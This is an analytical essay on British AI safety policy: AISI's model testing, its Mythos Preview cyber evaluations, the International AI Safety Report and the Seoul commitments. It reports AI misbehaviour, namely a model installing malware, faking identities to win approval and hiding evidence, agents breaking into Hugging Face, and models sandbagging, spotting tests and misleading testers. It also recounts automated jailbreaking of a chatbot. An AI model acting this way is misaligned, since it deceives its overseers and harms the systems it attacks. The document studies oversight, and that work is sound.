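Tests in chemistry and biology mainly assess whether a model makes it meaningfully easier for an attacker to cause harm. DSIT argued that only governments can run some of these tests, because they require very sensitive knowledge. This may be the best argument for a state body, since a private auditor could in principle do most of the rest.

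Autonomy tests measure abilities that would help a model escape human control, such as copying itself to other computers and sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming in a test. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that success rates on the self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. These tests measure component skills under controlled conditions, so passing them is not the same as escaping. Eastern Eye reported in August 2026 that, during a test, Anthropic's Mythos model had tried to install malicious software, invented identities to get its actions approved and rewritten files to hide the evidence, all without specific instructions. Researchers stopped the test after about an hour.

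AISI also tests the safeguards that are supposed to make a model refuse dangerous requests. In a session that The Indian Express described, four testers asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, but the effort required varies. For certain kinds of request, one of two models released six months apart took its experts 40 times as much effort to break as the other.

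AISI gives the results to the developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. In *Our 2025 year in review* (2025), Adam Beaumont, AISI's interim director and a former head of AI at GCHQ, cited dozens of vulnerabilities that AISI had found in biosecurity tests with OpenAI and Anthropic. He also described briefings and exercises to prepare national security officials for new capabilities. Ministers had a more direct link to AISI because its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also Starmer's adviser on AI.

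AISI publishes some results for individual models, research papers (including a study of AI persuasion with over 76,000 participants) and the Trends Report, which first came out in December 2025 and drew on two years of tests. It shares much of its other work only with certain companies and government agencies. There are good reasons not to publish a working method for extracting an anthrax recipe from a model, but outsiders then have to take AISI's word for how serious a flaw was and whether the company fixed it.

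### Claude Mythos Preview and the 32-step attack

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was the only government organisation outside the United States with access for safety testing. It published its findings on 13 April in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

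The model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each of these tasks tests one skill, whereas a real attack on a company requires many steps in sequence. AISI had therefore built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimated that a human expert would need 20 hours. The testers gave the model up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes) per attempt and counted the steps it completed.

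Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic. It could not complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents the systems that run industrial machinery. However, it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so the simulation did not really test its skills on industrial systems.

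Anthropic then gave AISI a newer version of the same model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 for the earlier version, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, two equally good models could easily score 3 and 6 by luck, so the higher score on The Last Ones is weak evidence of improvement by itself. The result on Cooling Tower is better evidence, because no model had completed it before.

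| Model | The Last Ones, completed attempts | Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | not completed |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | no result given |

The simulation was easier than a real attack because the model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm had no consequences. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it was inside them, but that nobody could yet say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably have produced higher scores, and a government that relies on low-budget tests may underestimate the risk. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute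 warns* (2026) reports that AISI returned to this problem in July.

Without AISI, British ministers would have had to rely largely on what Anthropic told them about Mythos Preview. The public could not try the model, and sceptics accused the company of exaggerating, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* recounts. AISI had run the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos Preview fairly with earlier models, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out. It could tell ministers that the advance was real and roughly what sort of organisation was at risk.

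The GPT-5.5 result was arguably even more useful. It showed that a second company's model could complete the same attack, so Britain could not rely on Anthropic's restraint to keep such abilities out of circulation. AISI was also tracking how quickly these abilities were improving. In February 2026 it had estimated that the length of cyber task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, down from an estimate of 8 months the previous November. Both new models exceeded that trend. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, which makes its figures for the strongest models less certain, and it said it was too early to tell whether progress had permanently sped up. But even a rough figure can help a government decide how soon its hospitals and power companies need better defences.

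### Inspect

In May 2024 AISI released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, free for anyone to use. A tester supplies a set of tasks, a method for putting them to the model and a rule for scoring the answers. The software runs the test and records what happened. Another team can then run the same test on a different model, or check the first team's work, without rebuilding the test.

Hogarth presented the release in the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) as a way to coordinate work across borders and institutions. AISI has since added related tools, including InspectCyber for cyber tests and ControlArena for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Beaumont claimed that governments, companies and academics around the world used them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) provides some outside support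 for this, naming several other national institutes and independent evaluators as users, including some in the United States.

A government that wants to test models can therefore start with British software, which is built on some British assumptions about what makes a good test. This influence is less visible than that of a declaration, but it will probably last longer. However, a laboratory may use Inspect only because it works, without having any view on whether states should test AI.

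### Building expertise as a way to promote a norm

It would have been hard to establish through declarations alone that governments should test frontier models, because many people doubted that they could. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had said in May 2023 that nobody in government could get the technology right. Hogarth quoted the remark in the taskforce's first report and set out to prove it wrong.

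A working institute shows other governments that such a body can be built and gives them something to copy, from job descriptions to software. Several have since set up institutes of their own. It also changes what people expect of companies. Once the leading developers have routinely submitted their models to a public body, a developer that refuses has to justify its refusal, and Finnemore and Sikkink recognise a norm by this need for justification.

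The Center for AI Safety gave the Collingridge dilemma as a further reason for building expertise first. Rules are easiest to make while a technology is new, but nobody yet knows what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, the technology is widespread and rules are hard to make. A testing body can help people learn the effects sooner.

One objection is that AISI's findings change little because it has no power to enforce them. It has no legal right to see a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it one would take legislation. In September 2026 it lost some of its access for 17 days after the White House intervened. It cannot delay a release or order a repair, however bad its findings. It has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, and companies have kept releasing new systems. Voluntary testing could even make matters worse if a government test reassures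 the public about a model that the government had no power to stop.

The Mythos case gives this objection some support. Anthropic's decision to keep the model from the public probably mattered most for safety, and the company announced it before AISI published anything. AISI then confirmed that there was reason to worry, but if Anthropic had chosen to release the model, AISI could only have advised against it.

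AISI's defenders can reply that it does change what companies do. In March 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that AISI's tests had identified a large number of vulnerabilities in AI models (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The testers' accounts of developers fixing flaws and reporting back are credible, since companies have their own reasons not to sell a product that explains how to make anthrax. It is much harder to say how many of these flaws the companies would have found anyway. The 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break two models shows that safeguards can improve, but not whether AISI or the companies were responsible.

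AISI's lack of power may also be part of why companies give it access, since they have less to fear from showing an unreleased model to a body that cannot ban it. A regulator with a legal right of access would not need their goodwill, but Britain in 2023 had neither the law nor the staff for one, and waiting for both would have meant years without any tests.

The government can also act on a warning without changing the model, by patching its own systems, advising businesses and planning for emergencies. In October 2026 it extended two pilots that had used AI to find and fix over a thousand possible weaknesses in government systems, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Better defences reduce the damage from a cyberattack whichever company's model the attacker used.

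These replies show that testing is worth funding. They don't answer the objection in its strongest case, a model so dangerous that its developer should not release it, or perhaps even finish building it. Better defences would be of limited use against loss of control, and a company under commercial pressure might ignore private advice. Some participants at Bletchley had already proposed that developers should have to prove such models safe before deployment. Three years later, AISI could supply much of the evidence needed to decide whether to allow deployment, but Parliament had given nobody the power to make that decision.

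## The international scientific report

AISI's tests gave British ministers their own view of how dangerous a model was, but other governments had less reason to rely on a British agency that keeps many of its findings confidential. The papers on AI risk that Britain published in October 2023 had the same weakness because they gave one government's opinion. Governments that disagree about whether a danger exists are unlikely to agree on what to do about it, so Britain wanted an account of the science that other states would regard as partly their own.

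The mandate for the report came from the Bletchley Park summit. A week later, Scully told Parliament that every country attending had welcomed a British plan for a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal to chair it. Bengio had won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and had signed the extinction statement of May 2023.

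### The climate panel as a model

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which Sunak had named as an inspiration, has assessed climate science for governments since 1988. The UK government also said the Report's guiding principles were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC. Britain mainly borrowed the idea that scientists should summarise existing research for governments without recommending policies. The Report and the IPCC work quite differently in most other respects.

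| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes | Scientists nominated by governments and observer organisations, and selected by an elected bureau | Experts selected by the chair |
| Government approval | Governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line | Government nominees comment, and the chair decides the wording |
| Frequency | A full assessment every five to seven years or so, with special reports in between | A full edition about once a year, with shorter updates |
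| Who pays | Mostly member governments, through voluntary contributions | Britain commissioned it and provides the secretariat, with staff from a Canadian institute |

Line-by-line approval is slow and lets a few determined governments delay or soften a sentence, but a minister whose officials approved the text cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. Britain gave up that advantage to produce the report faster. Bengio delivered a first version six months after the summit, which would have been nearly impossible if 30 governments, including China and the United States, had needed to agree on every line.

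The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposed a different approach for a separate UN panel. The proposal would have let an advisory council amend the text by a two-thirds majority to encourage political support.

### Who controls the text

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules for the first edition. The chair decides the scope, picks the writers and has the final say on the text.

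An Expert Advisory Panel comments on drafts. Every country invited to Bletchley Park could nominate a member, as could the EU, the UN and later the OECD. The panel meets at least twice for each report and sees a near-final version. If its members cannot agree, the chair decides, so no government can force the removal of a passage. Members who still object can record their views in a footnote or an appendix.

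Not all the panel's members were scientists. The UK government's membership list from July 2025, titled *International AI Safety Report*, includes professors and chief scientific advisers, but also France's national coordinator for AI and a lawyer from the US Commerce Department. The government expected members to share and promote the findings in their own countries, so the panel was meant to spread the norm as well as check the text.

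AISI hosts the secretariat, with help from Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The secretariat recruits writers, collates the panel's comments and advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers.

### The editions

*International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) presented the interim findings of 75 experts in May 2024, with a panel from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The experts found no strong evidence that current models helped people to make biological weapons, and no substantial evidence that models could automate sophisticated cyberattacks. They broadly agreed that current systems could not escape human control, but disagreed about how plausible a future loss of control was, when it might happen and how hard it would be to prevent.

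Only one of the 32 panel members, Ireland's nominee Ciarán Seoighe, recorded a dissent. He found the tone excessively negative and feared that readers would think the outlook bleak whatever anyone did, which would reduce the Report's influence on policymakers. He also considered the lack of attention to human rights assessments a significant omission. Bengio had kept companies out of the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, but he invited them to submit evidence for the next edition.

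The first full edition followed in January 2025. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) puts the number of experts at 96, which the British government rounds up to 100. The OECD had joined the panel, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Chinese developer Zhipu now reviewed drafts.

By then the evidence on weapons was stronger. In new experiments, a model sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access did, and one developer raised its rating of the biological risk from low to medium. Experts remained divided on how likely loss of control over AI was within the next several years. Some thought it implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm would be severe.

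This edition also described an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts on thin evidence may adopt useless measures, but if it waits for better evidence it may be too late to prevent the harm. An example arose before the report was published. Within weeks of the experts finishing writing on 5 December 2024, OpenAI announced results for its o3 model, including a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that Bengio had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note reminding readers that AI had advanced since the experts wrote their assessments.

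AI was changing too fast for even a yearly report, let alone the years the IPCC can take over a climate assessment, so Bengio began to issue shorter updates. The UK government published the first, on new capabilities and risks, in October 2025. By then, several leading developers had added safeguards against the misuse of their models' knowledge of weapons, and a few laboratory studies had found models that recognised a test and misled the testers. The second update followed in November and, according to the government, covered research on managing the risks.

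The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with a panel from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It narrowed the subject to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. It found that criminals and state-linked groups were using AI in cyberattacks, but that it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. Several developers had released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

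Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems still lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It had also become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves differently under test could hide a dangerous capability from a government tester such as AISI.

### The United States withdraws its support

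The United States did not back the 2026 edition. It had nominated panel members for the first two reports and still had one in July 2025. Every other country on the 2025 panel, including China, remained in 2026. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts and then declined to sign the final version.

It is unclear whether they objected to the findings or to the whole idea of an international report, though the second seems more likely. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes the White House adviser Michael Kratsios, who made the remark in the headline at a summit in New Delhi less than three weeks after the Report came out.

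The United States' refusal to support the report probably did little harm to the text. Researchers at American universities still helped to write it, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed it. The refusal did more harm diplomatically, because the United States is a critical state for any norm on frontier AI. It refused even though it had almost nothing to lose by supporting a report that recommends no policies.

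### Did governments gain a common vocabulary?

A human rights lawyer writing for Opinio Juris argued that the Report was carefully crafted to establish political as well as scientific consensus. Bengio similarly called it a "common basis for policymakers around the world" in Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety*.

Some ministers have adopted the Report's language, at least within the Report itself. In a foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, highlighted model evaluations, thresholds for dangerous capabilities and "if-then" commitments, under which a developer promises to take certain precautions if its model reaches a given level of ability. He combined these with India's priorities, such as fair access to computing power.

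The Report has also reached people who had no part in the summits. The Australian government presents the 2025 edition on its website and updated the page in June 2026. China Daily covered the second edition, and The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns* describes its presentation at a university in Kenya. These examples show that the Report has circulated, but a law or national strategy that relied on its findings would be much stronger evidence of influence.

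The UN has come closer to using the Report's ideas. In August 2025 the General Assembly created its own scientific panel on AI, with 40 experts from all regions. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that in July 2026 this panel described the evidence dilemma in very similar terms: governments need evidence to act, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel and may simply have brought the idea with him, which makes the similarity weaker evidence of British influence.

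The Report has probably done more to give governments a common reference than a common vocabulary. In the Report, "systemic risks" come from the widespread use of AI and include job losses. The EU's AI Act uses the same phrase for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Officials in Brussels and Delhi could easily agree that systemic risk is serious while meaning different things.

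### The host's influence

Britain had many ways to steer the Report. It chose the subject and the chair, and the secretariat is part of AISI, which has an interest in the conclusion that governments should test models. The 2026 edition is closer to Britain's original agenda than the 2025 edition was, and it justifies its narrower focus partly by quoting the Bletchley Declaration.

Governments had a similar worry about the UN. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* says they wanted the UN to handle only administration and logistics for its own panel, so that it would not drive decisions about the content.

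In reply, the UK government maintains that neither governments nor industry influenced the content, and Bengio wrote that the scientists' complete independence had been important to him. Both have an interest in saying so, so the text itself is better evidence. The 2025 edition covered bias, which Britain had left off the summit's agenda, as well as copyright and the environment. The experts also chose "general-purpose AI" as their main term, not Britain's "frontier AI". Their advisers included Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent sceptic about AI catastrophe. The narrower scope of the 2026 edition also has an explanation other than British influence, since it was meant to complement the UN panel's work rather than duplicate it. Britain seems to have influenced the question the experts were given much more than the conclusions they reached.

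### Hedged findings

A government that prefers to do nothing can find support in any edition of the report, because the experts disagree, the evidence is incomplete and the report recommends no policies. The hedging can be defended as accurate. The experts did disagree about loss of control, and claiming otherwise would have lost them the trust of many readers. The IPCC does not prescribe policies either. Across the editions, the evidence on cyberattacks and biological weapons also grew stronger within two years, and the report's description of the evidence dilemma includes a warning about the danger of waiting.

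This defence is only partly convincing. The experts explained why a government might have to act on incomplete evidence, but their rules prevented them from recommending how much evidence to require. That left the hardest part of the decision to ministers, and those who wanted to wait could do so without contradicting the Report.

The problem became more urgent in July 2026, five months after the second edition appeared, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UN panel published an assessment in September. In the United Nations' summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system.

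This does not quite refute the February judgement that current systems could not cause a loss of control. The Report defines loss of control as having no clear path to regaining control, and people did stop the incident. The UN panel's broader definition requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. A government reassured by the February edition would still have had good reason to reconsider.

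### Could the Report continue without Britain?

The UK government has promised to provide the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international home. AISI still hosted it in February 2026, though Britain's share of the work had fallen. Mila supplied two of the ten named staff in January 2025 and five of the fourteen a year later. The Report has also moved from the British government's website to its own.

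If Britain withdrew, Mila could probably keep the Report going for a while, provided somebody else paid for the staff it lost. The writers work at universities and institutes in many countries, and few of them depend on the British government. Keeping the remaining governments involved would be harder, because they first came together at Britain's invitation.

The UN panel is the most obvious successor. According to the United Nations, it publishes annual reports and shorter thematic briefs, and its mandate comes from the General Assembly rather than from a group of countries that one host selected. But the Council on Foreign Relations notes that governments could not agree on detailed working rules and settled for a vague resolution. Britain gave Bengio the final say over the report's text, and governments might not give a future chair the same authority. The panel's broader mandate, which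 includes culture, child safety and the economy, could also leave less room for catastrophic risk.

Bengio may be harder to replace than Britain. He chairs the Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the institute he founded supplies over a third of the secretariat's named staff.

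## How far other governments followed

In February 2026, 87 countries endorsed a declaration at an AI summit in New Delhi, the fourth in the series that Britain had started at Bletchley Park. That was about three times as many as had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but the New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". Britain had got other governments to meet regularly about AI, but it is much less clear that it had persuaded them to worry about catastrophic risk, or that those that did worry had needed its encouragement.

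### What governments agreed after Bletchley

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders issued a short declaration and ministers issued a longer statement. The Paris summit in February 2025 and the New Delhi summit a year later each produced one text.

| Text | Signatories | On catastrophic risk | On developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models | Particularly strong responsibility for safety; encouragement to be open about plans to measure and reduce dangerous capabilities |
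| Seoul leaders' declaration, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU, without China | No specific danger, only a "broad range of risks" | Particular responsibility; a mention of the companies' own commitments |
| Seoul ministers' statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, without China | "Severe risks" from help with chemical or biological weapons, and from models that evade human oversight | Particular responsibility; joint work with governments on safeguards and risk thresholds |
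| Paris statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China but not the United States or Britain | Nothing specific | A mention of the voluntary commitments from earlier summits |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, including the United States, China and Britain | Nothing | Support for "industry-led voluntary measures" |

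The ministers in Seoul were more specific about the dangers than anyone had been at Bletchley. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), they recognised that a model might help terrorists or other non-state groups to obtain chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They accepted that governments had an increasing role in promoting outside evaluation of models, and planned to propose thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe in time for the Paris summit.

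The ministers' statement was the high point for the British agenda, but Britain co-chaired the meeting, so the statement is weak evidence that other governments would have used such language unprompted. China, Brazil and Ireland had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration but did not join the ministers' statement, while Mexico and New Zealand did. An even smaller group joined the leaders' text, the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024): the G7 countries, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the EU. The leaders said less about the dangers and more about institutions, and promised to support the creation of AI safety institutes.

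The Paris statement contained no thresholds and was mainly about access to AI, jobs and the environment. Its signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety but added little on the subject themselves. The New Delhi declaration moved further away from safety. *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) sets out seven themes, including skills, energy efficiency and the use of AI in science. The passage closest to Britain's concerns calls security in AI systems important. In most of the other passages, governments "take note" of a voluntary platform or set of principles. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and weaker on binding commitments.

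Each host drafted its declaration around its own priorities, as Britain had done. Neither France nor India withdrew anything it had agreed at Bletchley or in Seoul, and it would be unfair to read a declaration about access to AI as opposition to safety. But the norm Britain promoted is not well established, because it dropped out of the text whenever another government did the drafting.

### The companies' promises in Seoul

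The most concrete result in Seoul came from companies. The British and South Korean governments announced that 16 developers had accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, lists the leading American developers alongside Mistral AI of France, Naver and Samsung of South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu of China.

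Each company promised to assess the risks of its models before deployment, to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how it would stay below them. It also promised to publish all this as a safety framework by the Paris summit. If nothing could bring a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model. No government had agreed to anything as strict at Bletchley. However, the companies chose their own thresholds, and no official body was responsible for checking whether they kept to them.

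Four more companies later joined the original 16. By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit METR. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* shows that six of the other eight, including Mistral and Zhipu, had published nothing, while IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Ten of the original 16 had therefore kept their most basic promise, which was to publish a framework. None of the three Chinese signatories had done so, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes.

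The published frameworks are mostly vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have broken a commitment. Aviation is a demanding standard for such a young industry, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural. But they calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so most of these companies could have done much better by copying practices already in use.

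*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it is often unclear whether companies follow their frameworks, and the known cases raise doubts. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a key safety report (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). That August, 60 British lawmakers accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written by Gallagher for the Midas Project, a campaign group, gives further examples. xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time, and said the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.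 OpenAI released a model with high cyber capability without some of the safeguards that critics thought its framework required, and replied that the wording was ambiguous.

These excuses are some evidence of a norm, because the companies argued that they had complied with the rule or that it did not cover the case, and neither denied that it owed an explanation.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds, which is hard to reconcile with what it accepted in Seoul. The Seoul text does allow a company's approach to evolve, provided it explains the change in public, and Anthropic did give reasons. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to design the original policy, said that it had put staff under enormous pressure to declare that a model lacked dangerous abilities. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, said that Anthropic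 could not bind itself alone while its competitors were "blazing ahead". The Seoul commitments were supposed to solve this problem by getting competitors to make the same promise, but they failed because nobody could enforce it.

By mid-2026 the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Axios reported this finding in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also credited five American developers with fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but judged that these had "weak teeth".

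In Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments that the firms made in Seoul but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. New York has passed a similar law. Britain helped to negotiate the voluntary commitments but has no such law.

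### Institutes in other countries

The United States announced its AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, a day before Britain announced AISI, CSIS notes, although the British taskforce had been at work since June. The American institute is nonetheless usually counted as the first to follow Britain's. It sat inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and had a different job from AISI, which was to turn NIST's existing guidance on AI risk into practical tests and technical standards.

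By October 2024, Japan, Singapore, Canada, France and the EU had also set up similar bodies, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024). It groups the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three are technical government bodies that deal specifically with the safety of advanced AI, put testing at the centre of their work and have no regulatory powers. The EU's AI Office differs because it enforces a law. South Korea and India had followed by 2025, when Opinio Juris counted seven institutes besides AISI, excluding the EU's office. Cavanaugh and Camilleri give a figure of ten other countries, but seven is safer because they link their figure to the May 2024 announcement that governments would form a network, when several of those countries had no institute.

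None of the institutes modelled on the UK's AISI is as large. Opinio Juris calls AISI the only well-resourced institute, and even the American one has a far smaller budget. Having fewer resources limits what the others can do, because testing a frontier model takes expensive computing power and staff whom companies also want to hire.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that other institutes often had British assistance, but they give no details. The clearest example of such help is Inspect, AISI's free testing software. Japan or Singapore could also learn from AISI's published work without any formal assistance, and most British influence may have spread this way.

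The newer institutes have also begun to contribute their own ideas. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three recent papers. Singapore's institute argued for testing whole products as people would use them, not only the models inside them. Canada's examined how much evaluators should disclose, given the risk of revealing dangerous information. France's asked what evaluators should do first when time, computing power and access are short, as they probably are more often at other institutes than at AISI.

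### The Network and the argument over its name

The ten countries and the EU that signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul also agreed that their institutes would work together, endorsing the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). In November 2024, governments launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to share knowledge and test models jointly, so that no institute would have to work everything out alone.

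American enthusiasm did not last. Opinio Juris reports that the United States did not take part in the second and third joint tests, which Britain helped to lead. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The United States and Britain, which had by then also removed "Safety" from AISI's name, proposed renaming the Network, but the other members refused. The director of South Korea's institute said of the change in British and American policy: "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear."

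This episode is some of the best evidence that the norm had become established outside Britain. Other governments were defending the word "safety" against Britain, which had popularised it, whereas nobody had taken over Hague's campaign.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government announced the new name, and Britain's new role as coordinator, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) pointed out the missing word in its headline. The Network still had this name in July 2026, when it met in Seoul and completed its first guidance on good practice in testing. Its ten members are Australia, Canada,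 the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, nor is India, although India has an institute.

The United States may have found the new name easier to accept. NIST published the Network's list of agreed testing practices on its website, under the title *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*, and the members wrote their July guidance to complement an existing NIST document. In May 2026 NIST also dropped "Safety" from the name of its consortium of outside organisations, and ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026) lists promoting American AI technology among the group's tasks. The members seem to have kept the Americans involved by describing the work as measurement. This is a reasonable compromise if the tests stay the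 same, since testing whether a model helps with bioweapons is just as useful under either name, but it would be a bad one if members gradually stopped testing for dangers that the US government does not want to discuss.

### Short of the tipping point

The 28 countries that agreed to the Bletchley Declaration make up about 15% of the UN's members, well short of the third that Finnemore and Sikkink suggested. Even a generous count that credits the EU's signature to all its members adds only the 21 that did not sign individually, for a total of 49, or about a quarter. The number of signatories also did not grow six months later in Seoul, where 27 countries signed the ministers' statement.

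The Paris statement came close to the threshold, and the New Delhi declaration passed it, with the endorsement of 45% of the UN's members. Those governments were endorsing different ideas from Britain's, chiefly that every country should share in the benefits of AI. If any norm about AI is spreading quickly between states, it is probably that one. At Bletchley, China had pressed for developing countries to have a greater role, while Britain was trying to focus on catastrophic risks.

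The record with the critical states is mixed. The Bletchley Declaration is still the only text from these summits in which both the United States and China acknowledged catastrophic risk. China did not sign either Seoul text, and the United States has since withdrawn its support from the Report. American behaviour on testing, however, suggests more agreement with Britain than American statements do. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that in September 2026 the White House asked leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished reviewing them. This was bad for AISI, but the dispute was over which government should see a model first. It makes sense only if both governments think that a state should examine frontier models before their release. In early 2023 neither government had a body for doing so.

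### What would have happened without Britain

Governments had many reasons unrelated to Britain to take an interest in advanced AI in 2023. The EU had been working on its AI Act since 2021. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, so ministers could try the technology for themselves. Scientists then warned of catastrophe in open letters. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. On the same day, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for companies developing advanced AI, which CSIS says covered security controls, information sharing and keeping the technology away from hostile groups.

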